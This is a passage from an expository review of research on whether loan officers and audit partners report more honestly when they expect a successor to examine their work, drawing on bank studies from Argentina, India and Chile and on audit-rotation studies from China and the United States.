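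In the model, a later confession does less damage, but the estimates for the bank show more. Officers lost an estimated 8% or so of their firms after earlier downgrades and about 14% after later ones. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that an officer bears more responsibility for a client the longer she has managed it. The difference is within the margin of error. If it is real, waiting did not reduce the damage from confessing, so officers must have waited because the firm might recover.

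### Older officers and heavy lenders

An officer with a long record has less to fear from one bad report, because the bank already has a settled opinion of her. Hertzberg and colleagues therefore looked separately at the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38. These officers did not lower their ratings as the handover approached, and exposure by a successor had no significant effect on the size of their portfolios.

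This result helps to rule out some other reasons why officers might be more candid before a handover. If the cause were a cooling friendship with the client, or the fact that the client's revenue would soon stop counting towards the officer's bonus, older officers should have changed as well as younger ones, but the older ones did not change.

In the detailed estimates, however, the older officers' ratings grew optimistic during the second year, much as the younger officers' did, and then stayed optimistic. If a secure reputation removes the fear of exposure, it should also remove the reason to hide bad news. Something else must have kept the ratings high, perhaps the officers' overconfidence in clients they thought they knew. If so, a bank could not rely on the prospect of a successor to correct the ratings of its most established staff.

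Officers who had increased their lending to a client the most had more to hide if the client failed. Their ratings were about twice as optimistic as other officers' in months 16 to 24. This fits the idea that people conceal bad news about their own decisions, although the bank may have given its fastest-growing clients to a particular kind of officer.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence about handovers comes from far fewer cases than the size of the dataset suggests. The median relationship lasted 18 months, and only 284 relationships had reached month 33 by December 2001. The first scheduled handovers came about three years into the data, so nearly all the evidence about them dates from late 2000 and 2001, when Argentina was entering a financial crisis. The outcomes include defaults from 2002, at the worst of the crisis. The comparison with other banks and the steady computer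 ratings make it unlikely that the crisis caused the cycle, but officers may behave differently in calmer times.

Successors seldom exposed anything. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the likely handover as in the six months after it. Hertzberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the threat was strong, because incumbents had already disclosed most of what they knew. Few downgrades could also mean that successors did not look very hard, but their ratings were informative at first, which suggests that they did. Because exposure was rare, the estimate of how much it harmed officers depends on few cases. Most officers were never exposed, and none were exposed more than five times.

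Portfolio size is an imperfect measure of reputation. The bank often passed defaulting firms to specialists, so an officer could lose a troubled client without any damage to their reputation. For an officer with ten clients, losing one would shrink the portfolio by 10%, which is most of the estimated reduction after an officer reports bad news. The larger reduction after exposure is harder to explain this way.

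Research on other financial firms supports the assumption that bad news harms careers. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2016) used employment histories to show that corporate bankers were more likely to leave their jobs after their loans ran into trouble. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2018) found that Moody's tended to promote accurate analysts but was less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. An analyst who correctly reports bad news may therefore gain from being accurate but lose from being negative, much like the incumbent in the model.

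The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't compare the bank with one that has no rotation rule. It shows that ratings were better when a handover was near than when it was distant, but not whether the rule improved ratings over the whole three years, or whether a two-year or five-year rule would have worked better. Hertzberg and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no conclusion about how often a bank should rotate its officers. They suspect that more frequent rotation would have been costly, because the bank put up with misleading ratings in the second year instead of moving its officers sooner.

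In 2025 the economics index EconPapers listed 158 works that cite Hertzberg and colleagues, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with monthly ratings from another bank. In *A Closer Look at Credit Rating Processes*, Dinkelaker, Mattig and Morkoetter studied changes in the analysts who rated large American companies between 2002 and 2015. Ratings changed more often after a new analyst took over, and tended to fall. A good deal of the bad news therefore came out after the handover, whereas in Argentina most of it came out before. This is what we would expect if the benefit came from the new analyst's fresh look. The order of events can be misleading, however, because Kisgen and colleagues found that Moody's was more likely to assign a new analyst to a company after downgrading it. In the closest study of loan officers, Bhowal and colleagues found that rotation harmed lending at an Indian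 bank.

### The proposal for randomised rotation

Officers who kept their clients had also improved their ratings, so Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could choose at random which officers to move. It would still get more honest reports and, with fewer handovers, would lose less knowledge of its clients. They also suggest making rotation more effective by penalising officers whose successors expose them.

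The two suggestions depend on each other, as a rough calculation shows. If the penalty for exposure is 2.3 times the penalty for confession, hiding a problem stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 43%. With a 58% chance of a handover, the successor would have to find about three-quarters of hidden problems. If the penalty for exposure is 4.5 times as large, she would need to find only about 38% of them. If the bank reduced the chance of a handover to 30%, even a successor who found everything would not deter the incumbent at the lower penalty, and at the higher one she would have to find about three-quarters of hidden problems. The calculation leaves out later handovers and the chance that the firm recovers, but a bank with fewer handovers would probably need harsher penalties or more thorough successors.

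A bank could randomise rotation in two ways. It could set a date and then draw lots to decide who moves, which resembles what happened in Argentina. Or it could move people at any time without warning, in the hope of keeping them honest throughout. The second-year ratings give some reason to doubt that moving people without warning would work. Officers already had a chance of just under 5% each month of losing a client, or as much as 46% over a year, and they hid bad news anyway. Some of those moves happened after a client had got into trouble, so this was not a clean test, but it suggests that a risk concentrated around a known date has more effect than the same risk spread over many months.

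Surprise moves may also be harder on borrowers. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank could expect the officer's absence. A lottery on a known date would keep some of this advantage, since every officer, including those who ended up staying, would have time to prepare her files for a successor.

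Random checks can improve loan ratings without rotating officers. Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, studied the American regulators' programme for examining large loans shared between several lenders. Among otherwise similar loans, regulators chose which to examine effectively at random. Examinations made banks' inflated internal ratings more realistic, and the effect spread to other loans held by the same bank. Gaul and colleagues attribute this wider effect to banks learning from the examination, so it does not necessarily show that anyone feared being next. The officer also keeps her client after an examination, so the bank does not lose what she knows.

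## Bank studies in which discovery was difficult or careers were less at stake

The Indian bank that Bhowal and colleagues studied had a three-year rotation rule much like the Argentine one, but its officers lent to farmers who kept no accounts, so a successor could find little to hold against her predecessor. The data cover 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches between October 2005 and May 2012. About two-thirds of the loans came from officers who left on schedule, and most of the tests use only those loans.

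Each branch had one loan officer, its manager, who met every borrower in person and could approve loans of this size on her own. The median loan was 30,000 rupees, or about $450. The farmers each worked less than two hectares, filed no tax returns, and had neither a savings account at the bank nor a public credit history, so the officer had to rely mostly on her impression of the farmer and the standing crop. The only useful hard information was whether the farmer had repaid the bank before.

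Every loan ran for twelve months, and the farmer owed all of it, with interest, in a single payment at the end, so the bank could not spot trouble early from missed monthly instalments. An officer who handled a loan from start to finish had no other officer to blame if the farmer did not pay. But a loan made late in a posting fell due under the successor, and if it was not repaid, the bank faced the problem of shared blame that Holmström described.

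### Defaults on loans that would outlast the posting

Scheduled moves came between months 33 and 39, so a loan made in month 27 or later almost always fell due after the officer had gone. For each month from 21 to 35, Bhowal and colleagues compared the default rate on loans an officer made from that month onward with the rate on her earlier ones, allowing for differences between officers, borrowers and seasons. They found no significant difference up to month 26. From month 27, the later loans defaulted more often, and the gap widened with every month.

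They then took 36 months as the expected length of a posting and looked at loans made near its end.

| When the officer made the loan | Increase in default, percentage points | Increase relative to the average default rate of 63% | Increase when comparing loans to the same farmer, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six months | 10.0 | 16% | 11.4 |
| Last three months | 17.5 | 28% | 14.3 |
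| Last month | 21.6 | 34% | 31.9 |

The article gives the main results as 10%, 18% and 22%, but these are percentage points, because the outcome is whether a loan defaulted. The third column converts them into relative increases. The periods overlap because the last six months include the last three.

The average default rate was 63%, with loans counted as in default as soon as the farmer missed the due date. Only 27% stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing. Seizing a farmer's land was politically difficult, and many farmers paid late. The results therefore show more about late payment than about the bank's permanent losses.

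Loans that actually passed from one officer to another defaulted 42 to 48 percentage points more often than loans that did not. The increase appeared for 36 of the 44 officers and in 13 of the 14 branches. This consistency matters because all of an officer's loans share one handover date, so the evidence is closer to 44 independent cases than to 43,771. Bhowal and colleagues recalculated their margins of error to allow for this, and the results held.

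### Other reasons why the loans might have failed

The rise in defaults may not mean that the departing officer stopped trying. She might have been lending farmers new money to repay bad loans until her successor refused to continue. In that case, defaults would have risen because the successor was exposing old problems, which would count in favour of rotation. Defaults might also have risen because the successor knew too little about the district, or because farmers felt less obliged to repay a stranger.

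Officers who left late provide the most useful test. An officer who made a loan in month 26 would expect to leave before it fell due in month 38. If an administrative delay kept her at the branch until month 39, she collected the money herself. Such loans defaulted 15 to 33 percentage points more often than loans that officers had never expected to hand over. No successor had handled them, so a newcomer's ignorance, a broken relationship or a refusal to roll over the debt cannot explain the difference. It suggests that officers had chosen the borrowers less carefully.

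However, the size of this estimate depends on how officers' lending would otherwise have changed. Officers' loans generally improved with experience, and the calculation assumes a steady improvement, apparently of about two percentage points a month. On that trend, a loan made in month 26 should be about 27 points less likely to default than one made in month 12. Even if it were 15 points more likely to default than the trend predicts, it would still be safer than the earlier loan. The lower estimate therefore shows that officers did worse than expected given their experience, but not that their lending got worse. Bhowal and colleagues say that their main results do not depend on whether they include an officer's time in the post.

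They also tested the alternative explanations separately. Farmers who had borrowed only once from the departing officer had no old loan for her to conceal, yet their loans also defaulted more often when another officer took them over. To test whether lost relationships mattered, the researchers separated farmers who had borrowed from the same officer before from those who had not. Defaults generally rose in both groups. The difference between the groups changed direction across versions of the test, so it gives little evidence that lost relationships were the main cause.

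Loans made in the last week before a handover defaulted 39 percentage points more often than loans made in the first week after it. Both sets fell due about a year later, in the same season, and the new officer usually collected both. Her inexperience therefore cannot explain the gap, but she may have tried harder to collect the loans she had made herself.

Some officers moved early for reasons the researchers did not know. Their loans offer a rough comparison, since officers with little warning have less time to plan to reduce their effort. Among loans that changed hands, the default rate was at least 17 percentage points higher for officers who left on schedule than for those who left early. But even the early leavers' loans defaulted at a rate 33 to 41 percentage points higher if they passed to a successor. Planned slacking is unlikely to explain most of that increase. Bhowal and colleagues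 suspect that successors neglected the loans they inherited, though they call the evidence only suggestive. The same pattern would appear if successors lacked the previous officers' knowledge of the farmers.

By a rough calculation, officers' expectation of leaving could account for between a third and three-quarters of the increase in defaults among loans that changed hands. The handover itself, through neglect or disruption, would account for the rest. With one set of controls, loans that officers expected to hand over but kept defaulted 15 points more often, compared with 47 points for loans that changed hands. With a simpler set, the figures are 33 and 43 points.

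### Departing officers were careful where the record was hard

The only fact a successor could easily prove was that a farmer had defaulted before. Bhowal and colleagues therefore looked at 14,239 loans to farmers who had borrowed before. If the previous loan had defaulted, the new one was 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to have been made in an officer's last six months. Officers close to leaving chose farmers with better repayment records, but their loans defaulted more often.

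Anticipated discovery predicts this. A new loan to a known defaulter would leave written evidence of poor judgement, but a failure to ask about the farmer's plans or family would not. The number and value of loans, which superiors could also check, did not change significantly as officers prepared to leave.

The officers may instead have been cautious because looking up a past default takes a few minutes, while learning about a farmer takes much longer. An officer who had stopped visiting farms would have little except the record to go on, so she might reject past defaulters whether or not she feared her successor. Comparing branches where successors routinely reviewed old files with branches where they did not could distinguish the two explanations, but the study does not include this comparison.

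Successors seem to have distrusted the borrowers they inherited. A farmer whose loan had passed to a new officer was 4 to 15 percentage points less likely to get another within six months of repaying it, and those who did borrow again waited 33 to 40 days longer. Bhowal and colleagues think that the new officers knew their predecessors had chosen borrowers carelessly near the end of their tenure. If so, that carelessness harmed the farmers. A successor could turn down a borrower on suspicion, but could not use that suspicion to prove anything against a colleague.

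### Why the Indian and Argentine results differ

The contrast within the Indian bank is the best evidence that the prospect of a successor makes an officer more or less careful depending on whether the information can be verified. The same people, in the same months, took more care over the one fact others could check and apparently less over the facts nobody could. This could also reconcile the study with the Argentine one, where officers' ratings became more accurate as a handover approached. The Argentine borrowers were companies with accounts, loan documents and regular interest payments, so a successor had much more to check.

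Verifiability was not the only difference between the banks, though.

| | Argentine bank | Indian bank |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Small and medium-sized companies | Small farmers |
| Signs of trouble before the loan fell due | Interest payments and company accounts | Almost none |
| Outcome the researchers measured | Whether an officer's ratings predicted default | Whether the loans she made defaulted |
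| Main influence on an officer's career | Size of client portfolio used as a sign of standing | Years served |

The most important difference may be what the studies measured. The Argentine study measured how candidly officers reported on existing clients, while the Indian study measured how carefully officers chose borrowers. The Indian officers had no monthly rating to falsify, and the bank could see a missed due date without anyone reporting it, so they had little bad news to disclose before leaving. Both results could be true of the same officer, who might report more honestly on her old loans while taking less care over new ones.

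The type of loan also made slacking easier. If the farmers had paid monthly, some of the bad loans would have shown up before the officer left. Bhowal and colleagues doubt that monthly payments would have removed the problem, because an officer could have rolled over the debt until she left. They also argue that better documents would have reduced the effect but not eliminated it, because officers would have checked the tax returns and neglected whatever the returns did not cover.

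Promotion by seniority is harder to dismiss. The bank was partly state-owned, and years of service mattered most to an officer's progress. Annual appraisals counted loan performance, but only where the bank could attribute it to one person. An officer with a secure path to promotion has less to lose from exposure, so rotation might have disciplined her weakly even if every farmer had kept accounts. But seniority alone cannot explain why officers took more care over loans made in month 12 than in month 35, because it applied equally to both.

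Separating these explanations would require a change in verifiability within one bank. If the bank gave some branches access to a credit register and kept their loans, pay and rotation rule the same, defaults near the end of a posting should rise less in those branches. Neither study includes such an experiment.

### When a successor replaces a dismissed officer

Evidence from Chile shows why bad news after a handover is hard to interpret. *Does Soft Information Matters?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2011) uses records from 2006 to 2008 on 480 loan officers at BancoEstado, a large lender to small businesses. It compares 26 dismissals with 15 resignations, 43 periods of sick leave and 35 maternity leaves.

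After a dismissal, the share of clients who missed a payment in a given month rose by 1.4 percentage points, a 13% increase over the average. Drexler and Schoar suggest that the replacement had a reason to report bad borrowers and start with a clean portfolio. The dismissed officer could not have hidden a missed payment, but he could have prevented one by giving a struggling client a new loan. The client would then miss payments when the replacement refused to do the same.

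If disclosure were the main cause, missed payments should rise more after dismissals than after other absences. Yet they rose by 1.7 points when officers fell ill and by 1.2 points when they resigned. Serious illness is unrelated to the quality of an officer's loans, so disruption alone can produce an increase of this size. Clients may pay less promptly when the person they deal with is absent, or the replacement may not know whom to chase.

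| Reason for absence | Rise in missed payments, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Illness | 1.7 |
| Dismissal | 1.4 |
| Resignation | 1.2 |
| Maternity leave | 0.6 (not statistically significant) |

Other evidence suggests that dismissals did reveal some hidden problems. In the later, published version, Drexler and Schoar report that the bank became especially reluctant to approve new loans for clients who had long dealt with the dismissed officer. They think weak officers had been concealing old mistakes by renewing these clients' loans. But defaults began to rise in the month before the dismissal, before any successor had arrived. The bank may have dismissed the officers because of those defaults, in which case the state of the files affected the timing of the handover.

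The 2011 version also says that missed payments rose unusually sharply among the bank's larger clients with good credit scores when an officer was absent for any reason. Such firms were unlikely to run into difficulty just because a banker was away, so Drexler and Schoar infer that officers had been hiding existing trouble, which their absence disclosed. The figures do not clearly show such a rise. If the separate estimates for size, credit score and their combination can be added in the usual way, missed payments among these clients fell by about three percentage points.

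The Chilean evidence shows disruption more clearly than disclosure. Some disclosure probably occurred after dismissals, but the average increase in missed payments does not show how much.

The planned absences show that people also prepare for a successor out of concern for their clients. Officers going on maternity leave, who expected to return, arranged more loans beforehand, apparently so that clients would not run short while they were away. Officers who resigned usually had another job waiting and gave a few weeks' notice, and their clients did not find it harder to get credit afterwards. According to Drexler and Schoar, these officers had a reason to brief their replacements well, because Chilean bankers knew one another and a portfolio that collapsed after an officer left could damage his reputation.

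### Bankers who can easily find another job

Fear of exposure depends on what a person has to lose. Gao and colleagues studied 1,436 American corporate bankers and found that a downgrade, default or bankruptcy among a banker's borrowers raised the likelihood of leaving the bank by nearly 50% in relative terms. Those who left after such an event were more likely to take a lower position elsewhere. The effect was weaker for directors and for people with more than ten years' experience. Bankers who had put strict conditions in their loan contracts could often keep their jobs, which suggests that written evidence of care protected them when a loan went wrong.

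A banker with good offers elsewhere may worry less about discovery. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured these outside options by counting the senior finance staff that other American institutions hired each quarter. They gave more weight to institutions that a bank's former employees had joined one to three years earlier, since old colleagues are a likely source of news about openings. They left out people hired from the bank itself, so that trouble there would not automatically affect the measure.

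They then matched signatures on large corporate loan contracts to the signers' employment histories. They counted a loan's outcome as bad if a rating agency downgraded the borrower's bonds within two years. For bankers with average outside options, a bad outcome raised the chance of leaving within two years by 10.3 percentage points and within three years by 7.3 points. When outside options were one standard deviation better, the increases were only 2.1 and 1.0 points, so better options offset 80% to 86% of the apparent penalty.

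These figures come from only 499 loans. In a larger sample of 806, without controls for the banks' finances, a bad outcome had no significant effect on departures when outside options were average.

Departures are also hard to interpret as punishment, because good bankers leave for better jobs. The two-year estimates imply that better outside options raised departures by 6.0 percentage points among bankers whose loans had gone well and reduced them by 2.2 points among those with a bad loan. Most of the narrowing in the gap between the two groups came from successful bankers leaving more often. In the three-year estimates, departures rose in both groups, but more among the successful. The individual figures are imprecise, but they are consistent with banks being hardly more forgiving than before.

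Kecht and Schneider provide firmer evidence from the records of about 140,000 financial advisers. Advisers' misconduct is publicly recorded, and the researchers could compare advisers within the same firm and year. Misconduct raised the chance of leaving the firm by 44 percentage points when outside options were average and by 36 points when they were one standard deviation better, a reduction of 19%. When outside options were better, advisers who left after misconduct also found it easier to get another job in the industry.

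Bankers appear to respond to this weaker threat. When their outside options improved by one standard deviation, the chance that a bank lent to a company rated below investment grade rose by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The bank did not charge noticeably more for the extra risk. Younger bankers, who changed jobs more often, accounted for most of the deterioration among borrowers. In Argentina, too, younger officers were the ones who responded to the approach of a successor, so career incentives may work mainly on people with much of their careers ahead of them.

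Kecht and Schneider's result bears on anticipated discovery through the size of the penalties, although they did not study rotation or ask whether bankers disclosed problems. If a good job market reduces the penalties for being exposed and for confessing in the same proportion, confessing is still the better choice for a banker who compares only the penalties. But the difference between them shrinks, so a bonus or a client's goodwill can more easily outweigh it.

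The effect of anticipated discovery also depends heavily on whether the next employer learns what the successor found. The Chilean officers who resigned had jobs elsewhere but still took care over the handover, because their new colleagues might hear how their old loans had turned out. In Kecht and Schneider's model, other banks cannot see the defaults, so a banker who leaves before a loan fails escapes the consequences. In an ordinary rotation, the incumbent stays in the organisation, so a later discovery can still affect her.

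## Audit records from partners' last year before compulsory rotation

An audit partner leaves her successor more to check than the Indian loan officers did. The successor inherits her team's working papers, which record the tests it ran, the evidence it gathered and the reasons for its conclusions. In 2001 and 2002, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, several American supporters of rotation argued that auditors would work harder and more carefully if they knew another auditor would read their working papers. These supporters included John Biggs, who ran the pension fund TIAA-CREF; William Seidman, a former chairman of the agency that insures American bank deposits; and the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the accounting profession's self-regulation.

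Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued the opposite in 2012, saying that an auditor who is about to lose a client stops caring about the work. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) note in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that he was apparently among the first to use the phrase "fresh look", in testimony to the Senate in 2002. The two ideas are compatible, because an audit could get worse in a partner's last year and better in her successor's first.

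Biggs and Pitt disagree about the last year before rotation. A study that only compares the years before a rotation with the years after it cannot settle their disagreement, because it averages the last year with the earlier ones.

### Corrections to Chinese companies' draft accounts

Lennox and colleagues looked at the last year separately, using 6,341 audits of Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010. For each audit, they had both the accounts the company first gave its auditor and the accounts it published. Investors normally see only the published accounts. If a company's draft showed a profit of 50 million yuan and its published accounts showed 44 million, the auditor had required a correction of 6 million.

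Such a correction, or audit adjustment, is a fairly direct sign of good auditing because the auditor has to find the error and insist that the client correct it. Most researchers have no draft accounts, so they rely on discretionary accruals instead. These are the part of reported profit that reflects accounting estimates rather than cash, and that the company's sales, assets and profitability do not explain. A high figure may mean that the auditor let the company manipulate its profit, or only that the company had an unusual year. An earlier study of Taiwan that used accruals found no consistent benefit from rotating partners, and other researchers attributed that result to the measure.

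The number of adjustments is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how bad the company's draft accounts were. This would distort the comparison if drafts got worse just as a partner's term ran out, but there is no obvious reason why they should.

Lennox and colleagues found that adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the successor's first year. Biggs would have predicted the rise in the last year, whereas Pitt would have predicted a fall. The rise in the successor's first year suggests that the new partner took a fresh look and found errors the departing partner had not corrected.

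The rules set the date of a compulsory rotation regardless of the state of the client's accounts. Since 2004, a Chinese audit partner has had to give up a listed client after five consecutive years, or after two if the partner served the client when it first sold shares to the public. The partner must then stay away for at least two years. Two partners sign each audit report. The engagement partner does more of the fieldwork, and the review partner checks the result. Audits improved around the rotation of engagement partners but not around the rotation of review partners.

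This difference between the two kinds of partner fits anticipated discovery, because the engagement partner is responsible for most of what a successor would read. But she also deals most closely with the client, so the last year could matter because of that relationship instead.

### A departing partner has less to lose

Suppose an engagement partner earns 100,000 yuan a year from a client, and insisting on a large correction carries a 20% risk of losing that client. In her second year, with three more years of fees to come, insisting has an expected cost of 60,000 yuan. In her fifth year, the expected cost is zero because rotation will end her work for the client anyway. She may therefore demand corrections that she would have let pass before, even if she knows that nobody will ever open her working papers.

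These figures are invented, but the incentive is real in China, where audit firms usually give the profit from a client to the partners who brought it in and who run the audit. This incentive would produce the same rise in last-year adjustments as fear of the successor would. So although the overall result in Lennox and colleagues' study refutes Pitt's prediction, at least for these audits, it doesn't show that Biggs gave the right reason.

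Sorting adjustments by type could help to distinguish the two explanations, which a simple count cannot do. A partner who fears what her successor will find is likely to concentrate on errors that the working papers would reveal, including those she approved in earlier years. A partner who no longer fears losing the client is likely to become tougher on questions of judgement as well, such as how much of a doubtful debt the client will recover, where a successor could hardly prove her wrong.

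Knowing who the successor is would also help. Whether a stranger or an old colleague takes over the file should matter a great deal to a departing partner who fears exposure, but make no difference to one who is simply free of the client.

### Successors who had already worked with the departing partner

In *The Effect of Previous Working Relationship between Rotating Partners on Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2017) studied 454 compulsory rotations at Chinese companies between 2003 and 2009 in which the old and new partners belonged to the same audit firm. They called a rotation "connected" if the two partners had signed an audit report together before, which was true of 318 rotations (70%).

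Some of these handovers barely changed who did the audit. Partners told the researchers in interviews that the departing partner often chooses the successor, usually in private to avoid penalties from the regulator. Many departing partners kept working on the successor's audits, and in extreme cases they did the work themselves while the successor only signed. Zhang and colleagues cite a fraud of 1.7 billion yuan at the Shanghai Aijian Corporation, where investigators found that two accountants had signed reports prepared by the previous auditors without taking part in the audit. That fraud dates from 1998 to 2002, so the practice predates the rotation rule.

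The study measures quality by the size of discretionary accruals, which averaged about 12% of a company's assets. A fall counts as an improvement.

| Period | Change when the partners had not worked together | Change when they had |
|---|---|---|
| Departing partner's last year, compared with her earlier years | −3.3 | −1.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Successor's first two years, compared with all the years before | −4.0 | −1.9 |

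In the last year before a partner handed over to someone who was not a former co-signer, accruals, measured as a percentage of the company's assets, fell by more than a quarter of their average. There was no clear improvement when the successor was a former co-signer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that departing partners who know their successors worry less about being scrutinized by them and make less effort.

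Of the Chinese results, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of anticipated discovery. A partner's growing knowledge of the client should improve her fifth audit regardless of who succeeds her, and so should her approaching departure, if she is leaving for good.

However, 53% of partners with a connected successor took the client back after the two-year break, compared with 31% of the others. Connected partners may therefore have been lenient to get the client back, rather than because they trusted their successors to be discreet. Ruling this out would require comparing connected and unconnected partners who never came back. Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison for the last year before rotation. They do report it for the years after the handover, when the difference was statistically significant only among partners who returned.

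The result is also statistically weak, because the difference between the two groups in the last year is significant only at the 10% level. The article gives this difference as 2.1 points in the text but 2.3 in its table. The test also does not control for differences between calendar years. A partner's last year always comes after her earlier ones, so if Chinese accounts were becoming more reliable, last years would look better for that reason alone. Such a general trend would inflate the improvement in both groups, though, so it should have less effect on the difference between them.

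Another difficulty is that departing partners influence who succeeds them. A partner with something to hide has the strongest reason to pick a friend, so poor audits and friendly successors could occur together even if the friendship changed nobody's effort. Picking a friend would then suggest that partners fear a stranger reading their files, but a partner who only wanted her client back would do the same.

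Another comparison supports the idea that the tie between predecessor and successor is what matters. In 60% of the rotations, only one of the two signing partners changed. Zhang and colleagues found that whether the newcomer had previously worked with the partner who stayed had no effect on how much audits improved after the handover. Having a familiar colleague on the audit therefore does not seem to explain the weaker results.

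### Whether connected successors do worse audits

In a larger study, Jeffrey Pittman, Lin Wang and Donghui Wu dispute that connections between auditors harm audits after the handover. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes their research on 4,257 pairs of departing and incoming auditors in China between 2003 and 2015. (*Guanxi* means personal connections through which people exchange favours.) The researchers compared these pairs with about 53,000 others the audit firms could have chosen. Firms preferred successors who had worked with the departing auditor, especially where the client's accounts were complex.

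Pittman, Wang and Wu found no evidence that audit quality suffered. Connected successors were more likely to warn investors of a problem in the accounts by issuing a modified opinion. Wu's explanation is that after five years an auditor knows things about a company that are hard to write down, and she shares them more readily with someone she trusts.

If he is right, a friendly handover may help the successor find problems while making the predecessor less afraid of the consequences. The predecessor tells her where the difficulties are, and she can then warn investors about the client without blaming her predecessor for earlier audits, because a modified opinion is about this year's accounts and need not reveal that last year's partner should have objected too.

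The two studies disagree about the successor's work. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller improvement in accruals after connected rotations, while Pittman, Wang and Wu found more warnings. They may disagree partly because they used different measures and partly because firms sent connected successors to more complex clients. The disagreement does not affect Zhang and colleagues' finding about the departing partner's last year, because the larger study, by Pittman, Wang and Wu, compared the work of successors.

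### American partners over a five-year term

In the United States, partners must also rotate after five years, but they stay away for five years instead of two, so they have less hope of getting a client back. Gipper and colleagues obtained confidential records from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, covering 3,333 companies and the six largest audit firms that the regulator inspected every year. The records run from 2008 to 2014 and contain 3,852 changes of engagement partner, of which 62% came at the five-year limit.

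The researchers had no draft accounts, but they had several other signs of audit quality, including accruals, later corrections of the accounts, auditors' warnings about weak internal controls, and faults that inspectors found in the audits. Inspectors from the PCAOB found a fault in 34% of the audits they examined, and the firms' own inspectors found one in 26%.

On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term. Accruals changed by about 0.02% of a company's assets with each additional year, and the sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.07%. The only detectable change was in restatements, which companies announced more often in the first two years after a new partner arrived. Gipper and colleagues concluded that a fresh look had little benefit.

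Their results count against Pitt's view that departing partners stop caring, but they do not show that these partners become more careful. The main test is for a steady rise or fall over five years, so it could miss audits getting worse in the middle of a term and recovering at the end, as ratings did at the Argentine bank. For example, scores of 5, 3, 2, 3 and 5 in successive years have no overall trend, although the last year is much better than the third.

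American auditors may also have had less room to improve in their last year, because the threat of lawsuits and annual inspections gave them reason to fear discovery throughout their terms. Gipper and colleagues suggest that these pressures, together with a fairly short limit, prevented the decline that rotation is meant to address. If so, the lack of a decline doesn't show what partners would do without a limit. CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, reported on studies in two American accounting journals that found no significant fall in quality over partners' five-year terms, and thought these findings made compulsory changes of audit firm less likely. But these studies have the same problem, because every partner under the rule knows that someone else will take over within five years.

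### Incoming partners who shadow their predecessors

In the same records, the median engagement partner spent 293 hours a year on a client, about 4.5% of all the hours her firm spent on the audit. Partners worked more hours in their first year with a client. Their hours fell in the fourth year and fell further in the fifth.

Taken alone, the drop in the fifth year looks like the loss of interest that Pitt described. It could also mean that experienced partners need less time. Newer partners, who had the most to learn, cut their hours more sharply in the last two years, which fits the second explanation.

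The total hours of all the partners on an audit rose in the fifth year, while the engagement partner's own hours fell. Gipper and colleagues think the incoming partner was already following the outgoing one and taking over some of the work, which they call shadowing. The pattern was clearest at large clients, where firms choose the next partner long in advance. At these clients, the new partner's hours did not jump in her first official year, apparently because she had already done her learning.

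The evidence for shadowing is indirect. The regulator recorded the hours of all partners together until 2011 and those of the engagement partner alone from 2012, so nobody has compared the two figures for the same audits. The records also do not show which partner worked the extra hours.

Shadowing could strengthen anticipated discovery. The successor is in the room while the departing partner decides whether to accept the client's figures, so the departing partner no longer has to imagine what the successor might find in the file. The successor can ask for an explanation at once and raise an error before the company publishes it. She also learns things that working papers leave out, such as which manager gave an evasive answer.

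But a year of overlap may also make the successor complicit. Unlike an ordinary successor, she has watched her predecessor's last audit take shape and may have done some of it. If she reports an error in those accounts six months later, her superiors will ask why she did not mention it at the time. She has also had a year to learn the client's explanations and get used to them. If she raises a problem privately during that year, the departing partner can correct it without anyone else finding out. That is good for the accounts, but it removes much of the career penalty that exposure seemed to carry at the Argentine bank.

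Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the shadowing partner has to do. If she only watches, she becomes familiar with the client without having to take a position. If the firm asks her to write down her own doubts before she takes over, she has a reason to look for problems and a record to protect her later. Gipper and colleagues' data do not show which approach firms took.

The records offer slight evidence that newcomers notice more when fewer of the old team remain. When a new engagement partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, companies were more likely to announce restatements, and auditors were more likely to warn of weak controls over accounts that later needed correcting. Gipper and colleagues caution that audit firms may replace several people at once because a client is already in trouble, in which case the trouble would explain both the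 new team and the corrections.

Shadowing in the United States brings the successor in before the handover, while connected rotation in China keeps some predecessors involved after it. Connected rotation is worse for anticipated discovery, because the predecessor can influence what the successor does with the predecessor's past work.

### Partners who leave before the limit

The fixed date matters because early rotations are linked to problems with the audit. Of the American rotations within audit firms, 38% came before the five-year limit. In the year before an early rotation, companies were more likely to have issued accounts that they later had to correct. Gipper and colleagues then set aside departures that retirement, promotion, a change of office or temporary leave could explain. The remaining partners were more likely to leave early after a restatement or after the PCAOB had found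 fault with the audit, particularly if the fault was serious. The explained departures showed no such pattern.

Bad audits therefore seem to cause early rotations, perhaps because the firm or the client wants the partner gone. This suggests that exposure harms partners' careers, which must be true for anticipated discovery to influence them. It also means that audits from the last year before a voluntary rotation will look bad even if the prospect of leaving makes partners more careful.

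Partners may also choose the date for their own benefit. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) suggests that some get round the rules by stepping down voluntarily and later returning to the client. Earlier research found that audits improved in the first year after a compulsory rotation. The successors who filled in for these partners did not do better audits, and a partner who arranges her own short absence has little to fear from her replacement.

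### Partners who know from the start that they will not stay long

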